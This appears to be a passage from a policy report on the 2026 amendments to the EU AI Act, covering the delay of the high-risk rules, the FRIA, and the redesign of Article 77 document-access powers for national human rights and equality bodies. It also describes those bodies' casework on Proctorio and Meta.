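The 2026 amendments kept the FRIA but changed how it relates to the data protection impact assessment, which EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data. The original wording, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, required the FRIA to "complement" that assessment. Deployers can now copy or refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment in the FRIA. This avoids duplicate work, but EDRi fears that some deployers will treat the data protection assessment as if it covered everything. That assessment may not explain, for example, how a benefits office will correct a wrong decision.

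### The second round: the Digital Omnibus

One part of the Commission's November 2025 package amended the AI Act, and the other amended a group of data laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The March 2026 statement contained five requests on the AI Act and three on the GDPR. One of the requests concerned the powers of the Article 77 bodies.

ENNHRI and Equinet also objected to how the Commission had prepared the package. The Commission had skipped an impact assessment on the grounds that the changes were "technical", and the networks considered the public consultation inadequate. EDRi made the same complaint and added that the Commission had relied heavily on discussions with industry. The networks were right that the changes were more than technical, since one change postponed the main part of the Act.

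Lawmakers did not have time for a full assessment, because the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and a postponement had to become law before then. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May and completed their votes in June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

### The delay

The Commission gave two main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and many national authorities and assessment bodies had not been set up on time. It argued that compliance would cost much more than expected without them.

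ENNHRI and Equinet replied that the standards are voluntary. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law, but the law applies with or without them. The Commission could also have issued its own "common specifications" to fill the gap. The networks accepted that late authorities might delay enforcement but saw no reason to delay the duties themselves. They added that a delay would penalise companies that had prepared on time.

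The Commission's argument about standards is stronger than its argument about assessment bodies. Without standards, a small company would struggle to work out how much testing for bias is enough. But among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Providers of hiring or benefits software check their own compliance, so a shortage of assessors does not affect them.

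The Commission had proposed a flexible start. The rules would apply once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or at the latest in December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the Council turned the latest dates into fixed ones:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing and credit scoring, 16 months later than planned;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, a year later than planned.

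Fixed dates give more certainty, but they rule out an earlier start if the standards are ready sooner. ENNHRI and Equinet had asked for the original date or, failing that, "minimal delays", but got neither. The FRIA duty moves to December 2027 along with the other rules for Annex III.

The effect can outlast the delay. A system that is on the market before the rules apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies. A company could launch a hiring program in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. EDRi warned that this encourages companies to launch early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

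### AI literacy and sensitive data

The 2024 Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such knowledge. The networks objected that untrained recruiters or benefits officers might not notice when a system was treating people unfairly, and opposed shifting the work from companies to an underfunded public sector.

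The final text is a compromise under which companies must still take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on smaller firms. The duty remains binding, although it will be harder to show that a company has broken it.

ENNHRI and Equinet partly agreed with the Commission on sensitive data. To check whether a program marks down Roma applicants, a developer needs to know which people in the test data are Roma. The GDPR specially protects data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things, and the 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The Commission proposed extending this permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models.

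The networks generally supported the extension but wanted to keep the condition that use of the data be strictly necessary. They also objected to the words "as appropriate", which could have let companies choose among the safeguards. The final text is close to what they asked for. It requires strict necessity in every case and applies all the safeguards, including deletion of the data once the company has corrected the bias. EDRi still opposed the extension, partly because regulators have little oversight of systems that are not high-risk.

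Outside their main requests, the networks also argued that duties should depend on a system's risk, not the company's size. They had less success with this, as the final law extends simplified documentation to "small mid-caps", which can have several hundred employees.

Parliament and the Council also added bans that the networks had not requested in March. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans also cover systems that can easily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

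### The separate GDPR proposal

The July 2026 regulation did not amend the GDPR, so it settled none of the networks' three data protection requests. The separate proposal was still open in June 2026, when EDRi warned that the AI deal would encourage industry to seek further cuts.

ENNHRI and Equinet want lawmakers to keep the current definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information could fall outside the GDPR for a company that cannot identify the person concerned, even if another company could. The networks also oppose new exceptions to the duty to tell people how an organisation will use their data.

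Their third request concerns Article 22, which restricts decisions made entirely by computer that have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the article is a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of cases where such decisions are allowed, and relaxing the requirement that automation be necessary for a contract. The networks fear this would make automatic rejections normal in hiring, housing and lending. The EU's data protection authorities also want to keep the prohibition.

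Article 22 of the GDPR matters most where the AI Act's main duties do not apply. If the supermarket's completeness check rejects a woman because of a gap in her CV, and no person looks at her application, Article 22 may give her a right to human review that the AI Act does not.

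## Supervising AI systems: Article 77 and the work of national institutions

An equality body that finds a suspicious hiring program in the EU database can use Article 77 of the AI Act to obtain documents on how the program works. So can an NHRI that counts as a fundamental rights authority. The EU rewrote the article in July 2026, a few days before it was due to apply, so the original right of access never took effect.

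### The procedure adopted in 2024

The original article gave its powers to national public bodies that supervise or enforce EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. Data protection authorities and equality bodies clearly qualify, because EU law requires states to have them. It is less clear whether NHRIs qualify, because they exist under national law. In *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025) note that a narrow reading would exclude such bodies. They prefer a broader reading covering any public body that safeguards rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, since the Act aims to protect those rights. Each state had to publish a list of its bodies by 2 November 2024 and keep it up to date.

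A qualifying body could request any documentation that the Act required for a high-risk system in Annex III, provided it needed the documents for its work. The article did not restrict whom the body could ask, so it could write directly to the company that made the system or the authority that used it. The body had to inform the market surveillance authority of the request but did not need permission. The documents had to be in "accessible language and format", which matters to human rights lawyers who cannot read a technical file.

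If the documents did not show whether someone had broken the law, the body could send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request for a technical test. The authority then had to organise one within a reasonable time, with the body's close involvement. The Act does not define what kind of test a body can request, which Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler consider a likely oversight. The body had to keep whatever it obtained confidential. This protects trade secrets, but Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler warn that it could also stop a body from sharing important information with civil society.

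Article 77 provides evidence that an NHRI can use with whatever powers it has under national law, such as making a recommendation or going to court. It does not let the institution fine a company or take a system off the market.

Article 77 bodies also need a reason to request information. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that providers must report problems to the market surveillance authority but not to Article 77 bodies, and they doubt that the bodies will use powers over systems they know nothing about. The Act partly fills this gap by requiring the market surveillance authority to tell Article 77 bodies about serious incidents reported to it, and to inform and cooperate with them when it identifies a risk to fundamental rights (ENNHRI, 2025). But the authority may fail to recognise discrimination.

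### What changed in July 2026

The table compares the original article with the version that the European Parliament and Council adopted in the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| | Adopted in 2024 | Amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered by a request | High-risk systems in Annex III | No such limit |
| Material | Documentation | Information and documentation |
| Whom the body asks | No restriction, but it must notify the market surveillance authority | The market surveillance authority, which gets the material from the provider or deployer if necessary |
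| Format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language and machine-readable format, sent electronically |
| Speed | No time limit | "Without undue delay" |
| Cooperation | Mainly on testing | A general duty on both sides to cooperate and assist each other |
| Testing | High-risk systems, on a reasoned request | Same wording |

The wider scope is an improvement. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler had criticised the original limit because it excluded general-purpose AI and AI in regulated products. IHREC, Ireland's NHRI, welcomed its removal in *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter to the Irish government. The change also helps with systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk rules. For example, an equality body that distrusts a program for checking job applications can now use Article 77 to ask for the provider's written reasons for the exemption.

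In return, the bodies lost direct access under the AI Act. In the recitals, the introductory text giving the law's reasons, the lawmakers explained that they wanted to reinforce cooperation and clarify which bodies benefit from Article 77. They presented the new route as a clarification too, although it is plainly a change. The amended article also mentions "streamlining procedures".

A single route could spare companies from receiving much the same request several times, since Ireland has nine Article 77 bodies and Spain has 22. IHREC also saw the risk of duplication and suggested a single national gateway for notifications and cooperation, though it did not want market surveillance authorities to control access. A company may also find it harder to ignore a regulator that can take its product off the market than an NHRI that can only publish a critical report.

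### ENNHRI's objections and the final wording

ENNHRI and Equinet opposed the new route in their March 2026 statement, which the College voor de Rechten van de Mens forwarded to the Dutch Senate. They expected delays and feared that market surveillance authorities would filter what they passed on. Article 77 bodies would depend on these authorities' capacity and willingness to act, and the authorities would have more work.

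The final text partly deals with the delays by requiring the market surveillance authority to act "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in days or weeks. Filtering remains a risk, because the article does not set out what a body can do if the authority refuses a request or sends an incomplete file. The networks had also objected that access was "subject to the conditions specified in this Article", and those words are still there. But the phrase covers only conditions set out in the article itself, chiefly that the body needs the material for its mandate and keeps it confidential.

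The networks got more of what they wanted on independence. Article 77 now expressly leaves the bodies' powers and independence untouched, and the duty to cooperate repeats this. ENNHRI and Equinet had also wanted the language on mutual assistance moved to a non-binding recital, but it stayed in the article, so a small NHRI may have to help a regulator that is short of human rights expertise.

The networks also argued that the new route could conflict with other standards. Article 8 of Directive (EU) 2024/1499, one of two recent EU laws on equality bodies, gives these bodies effective rights to the information they need to establish whether discrimination has occurred. The final recital largely resolves this conflict by confirming that Article 77 bodies keep any power they have under other EU or national law to ask companies and authorities for information directly.

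For NHRIs, the two networks relied on guidance under the Paris Principles that an institution should be able to examine any document without prior written notice. This argument is weaker, because Article 77 does not take away access that an NHRI has under national law, and a state that never gave its NHRI such access already had a problem complying with the Principles. The change will most hurt institutions with few investigative powers of their own, because they will depend entirely on the market surveillance authority.

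### A benefit-fraud case under both versions

Suppose an NHRI suspects that a city's program for scoring benefit fraud risk disadvantages migrants. Caseworkers investigate people with high scores, and migrants' organisations report that their members are investigated far more often than their neighbours. The city bought the program from a private company. Assume it is a high-risk system and that the company and the city have all the documents the Act requires.

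Under the 2024 version, the NHRI writes to the company for the technical documentation and to the city for its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and the system's logs. It tells the market surveillance authority about the requests. The documentation gives the system's overall accuracy but not its error rate for migrants, so the NHRI asks the authority to test the system. It explains which groups it wants to compare and helps design the test.

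Under the amended version, the NHRI sends its first request to the market surveillance authority. The authority should already have the results of the FRIA, because the city must notify it of them, but it has to ask the company for the technical documentation. The NHRI has to wait if the authority is busy, and may never learn about material the authority thinks is irrelevant. Once the NHRI has the documents, it can ask for a test as before.

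The NHRI may still be able to get some of the evidence more quickly. If it is also an ombudsman, national law may let it inspect the city's files, including the contract and the instructions to caseworkers. It will often have no such power over the private company, which knows how the program calculates the scores, so the loss of direct access under the AI Act matters most for evidence the company holds.

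The amended version is better if the city denies that its program is high-risk. Under the 2024 version, that dispute could have blocked the request. The NHRI can now ask for any documents the Act requires for the program, whether or not it is high-risk, but it can still request a test only if the program is high-risk.

### Few documents before December 2027

An NHRI that made such a request now would probably get very little. Article 77 covers material that exists because of the AI Act, and until December 2027 the Act does not require the company to write technical documentation or keep logs, or the city to carry out a FRIA.

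If the city's program is already in use by then, the later August 2030 deadline for older public-sector systems applies, unless the program's design changes significantly. An NHRI that asks about the program in 2028 may learn that it has no technical file.

The Act has required some documents on general-purpose models since August 2025, but an NHRI would learn little from a file on a language model about how a city scores benefit claims. The city may well have other useful papers, such as a data protection impact assessment or a purchase contract. Those were not created under the AI Act, so the NHRI would need another legal basis to obtain them.

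### Who is on the lists

Many states met the deadline of 2 November 2024 or at least published part of their lists of fundamental rights authorities, according to Paolucci's *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act*. Ireland published its list on 31 October. Greece named four bodies on 12 November, according to the *List of national authorities protecting fundamental rights* (2024) by the digital rights group Homo Digitalis. Six months after the deadline, Italy and Hungary had still not named any, according to Commission data reported in Kroet's Euronews article *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act* (2025).

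The lists range from two bodies in Slovakia to nine in Bulgaria and 14 in Portugal. Ireland's includes IHREC but also the electoral commission, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU's AI Act*. In Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Austrian government invites any organisation that believes it qualifies to write in and explain why. These differences partly reflect differences in national institutions, but they also suggest that governments were unsure which bodies the article was meant to cover.

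In April 2025 ENNHRI counted at least 15 NHRIs designated in 15 states: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, the Netherlands and Spain. It expected the number to grow. The Czech and Maltese institutions are not accredited, so a body does not have to meet the Paris Principles to be designated.

FRA gave a lower figure of 12 in the same month, based on replies from the institutions. Its table for 1 December 2024 marks only ten and leaves out IHREC, although Ireland had already listed it. ENNHRI's count is probably more accurate. The conflicting counts fit FRA's finding that many NHRIs and equality bodies were still uncertain about their position.

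Since the amendment, the bodies also need a market surveillance authority to request documents from. States had until 2 August 2025 to appoint one, along with a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that carry out outside assessments. By 17 June 2026, only nine states had both, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another 12 had appointed one of the two, announced their plans or had a bill pending, and six had neither. In any country that still has no market surveillance authority, an NHRI has a right of access but nowhere to send its request.

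### New tasks without new money

Governments have often given these bodies more to do without giving them more staff. FRA's *The contribution of national fundamental rights bodies* (2026) describes this as a persistent problem and asks states to fund each new task, including those under AI law, so that it does not undermine a body's core work. ENNHRI's members reported the same problem for its 2026 rule of law report.

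Equality bodies have better legal protection than NHRIs. The two EU directives on equality bodies require states to give them adequate staff and money and to consult them on relevant laws, but no equivalent EU law covers NHRIs. IHREC has used the directives to argue that Ireland must fund its work under Article 77, which it can do only because it is an equality body as well as an NHRI.

Even the directives do not guarantee stable funding. Belgium's federal government agreed in 2025 to cut the budget of Unia, an equality body, by 25%, according to FRA.

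### What members already do

NHRIs can do a lot without the AI Act. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, for example, is also an equality body and rules on individual discrimination complaints, though its rulings are not legally binding.

One case concerned Proctorio, software that the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam used to monitor students during online exams. A Black student complained that the software had trouble detecting her face and that she had to shine a lamp on herself to take her exams. In an interim ruling in December 2022, the Institute found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination on grounds of race, so the university then had to prove otherwise.

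In its final ruling in October 2023, the Institute accepted that the software had not put this student at a disadvantage, but it criticised how the university had handled her complaint. The ruling concerned only her exams and did not clear face detection software in general. The university won because it could produce evidence about those exams.

In February 2025 the Institute ruled that Meta had discriminated on grounds of sex in showing job advertisements on Facebook. Its algorithm showed vacancies for receptionists mostly to women, for example, even though the advertisers had not asked for this. Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, brought the complaint using research by the campaign group Global Witness.

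Both cases rest on Dutch equality law, which helped the complainants by requiring the other side to explain itself once they had shown enough to raise a presumption of discrimination. Someone still had to gather that first evidence from outside. The AI Act lists software that monitors exams or targets job advertisements as high-risk, so from December 2027 the Institute should be able to use Article 77 to obtain technical documents and check such explanations. In a case like Meta's, it would probably have to ask the European Commission's AI Office for them, because that office now supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms.

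The Danish Institute for Human Rights has concentrated on prevention. It wrote *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which includes a template questionnaire, with ECNL, a non-profit law centre. The guide has five phases and is mainly for public authorities and other deployers of high-risk systems, according to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*. Following the guide involves discussing an AI system internally, documenting its risks and checking it against human rights standards. An employee of the Dutch institution was among the experts who commented on the guide.

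The city in the earlier example could use such a guide before buying its program, when it can still easily change its plans. But the guide is voluntary, and a city that has already decided to buy may fill in the answers that suit it.

### Guidelines, the FRIA template and standards

Much of the AI Act's practical effect will depend on documents that the Commission and the standards organisations write. ENNHRI has been most active on the FRIA. The Act requires the AI Office to produce a questionnaire to help deployers carry out the assessment, and in April 2025 ENNHRI sent the Commission ten recommendations on it.

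ENNHRI wanted a public consultation on the template and fuller guidelines to go with it. It was concerned that organisations would leave the whole FRIA to their data protection officers, who may know little about other rights. It also wanted deployers to publish their findings and to consider harm to groups and society as well as to individuals.

ENNHRI's most useful suggestion was to begin with what HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method, calls "zero questions". Before working out how to make an AI system safer, a deployer would ask whether it needs the system, whether it has considered alternatives and what would happen if it did nothing. ENNHRI pointed to Rotterdam, where an assessment concluded that the city should not use a fraud detection system because of doubts about its transparency and legality.

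A template can prompt a city to ask these questions, but it cannot add to the duties in the Act. ENNHRI, for instance, wanted the Commission to "require" relevant expertise and consultation with affected people, although Article 27 requires neither. The Commission could recommend both in guidelines, which deployers could ignore.

ENNHRI also commented, with Equinet, on a draft EU note on how to interpret Article 77. IHREC's letter of December 2025 passes on one of their points, that a body should not have to give extended reasons when it asks for documents, because the Act requires a "reasoned request" only for testing. IHREC added suggestions of its own:

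- market surveillance authorities should tell Article 77 bodies about possible risks early, before deciding whether to open a formal evaluation;
- documents that a body cannot understand should count as insufficient, so that it can ask for a test;
- authorities should provide summaries of entries in the restricted part of the EU database, which Article 77 bodies cannot see.

The July 2026 amendment made part of this discussion outdated, because the draft note dealt with the original article. The suggestions about early warnings and the restricted database are still relevant, and a market surveillance authority could adopt them without a change in the law.

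ENNHRI has little record of work on technical standards. It appears to have no formal role in JTC 21, the joint committee in which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the AI standards. Equinet has liaison status with the committee, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed, what's next*. FRA signed an agreement in January 2026 to contribute its research and fundamental rights expertise (CEN and CENELEC, 2026).

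This division of labour makes some sense because standards work is slow and technical, and few NHRIs have staff to spare for it. But the standards will shape what companies document. If the bias-testing standard does not require separate error rates for migrants, the NHRI in the benefit-fraud case may find that the company's file is complete but lacks the information it needs.
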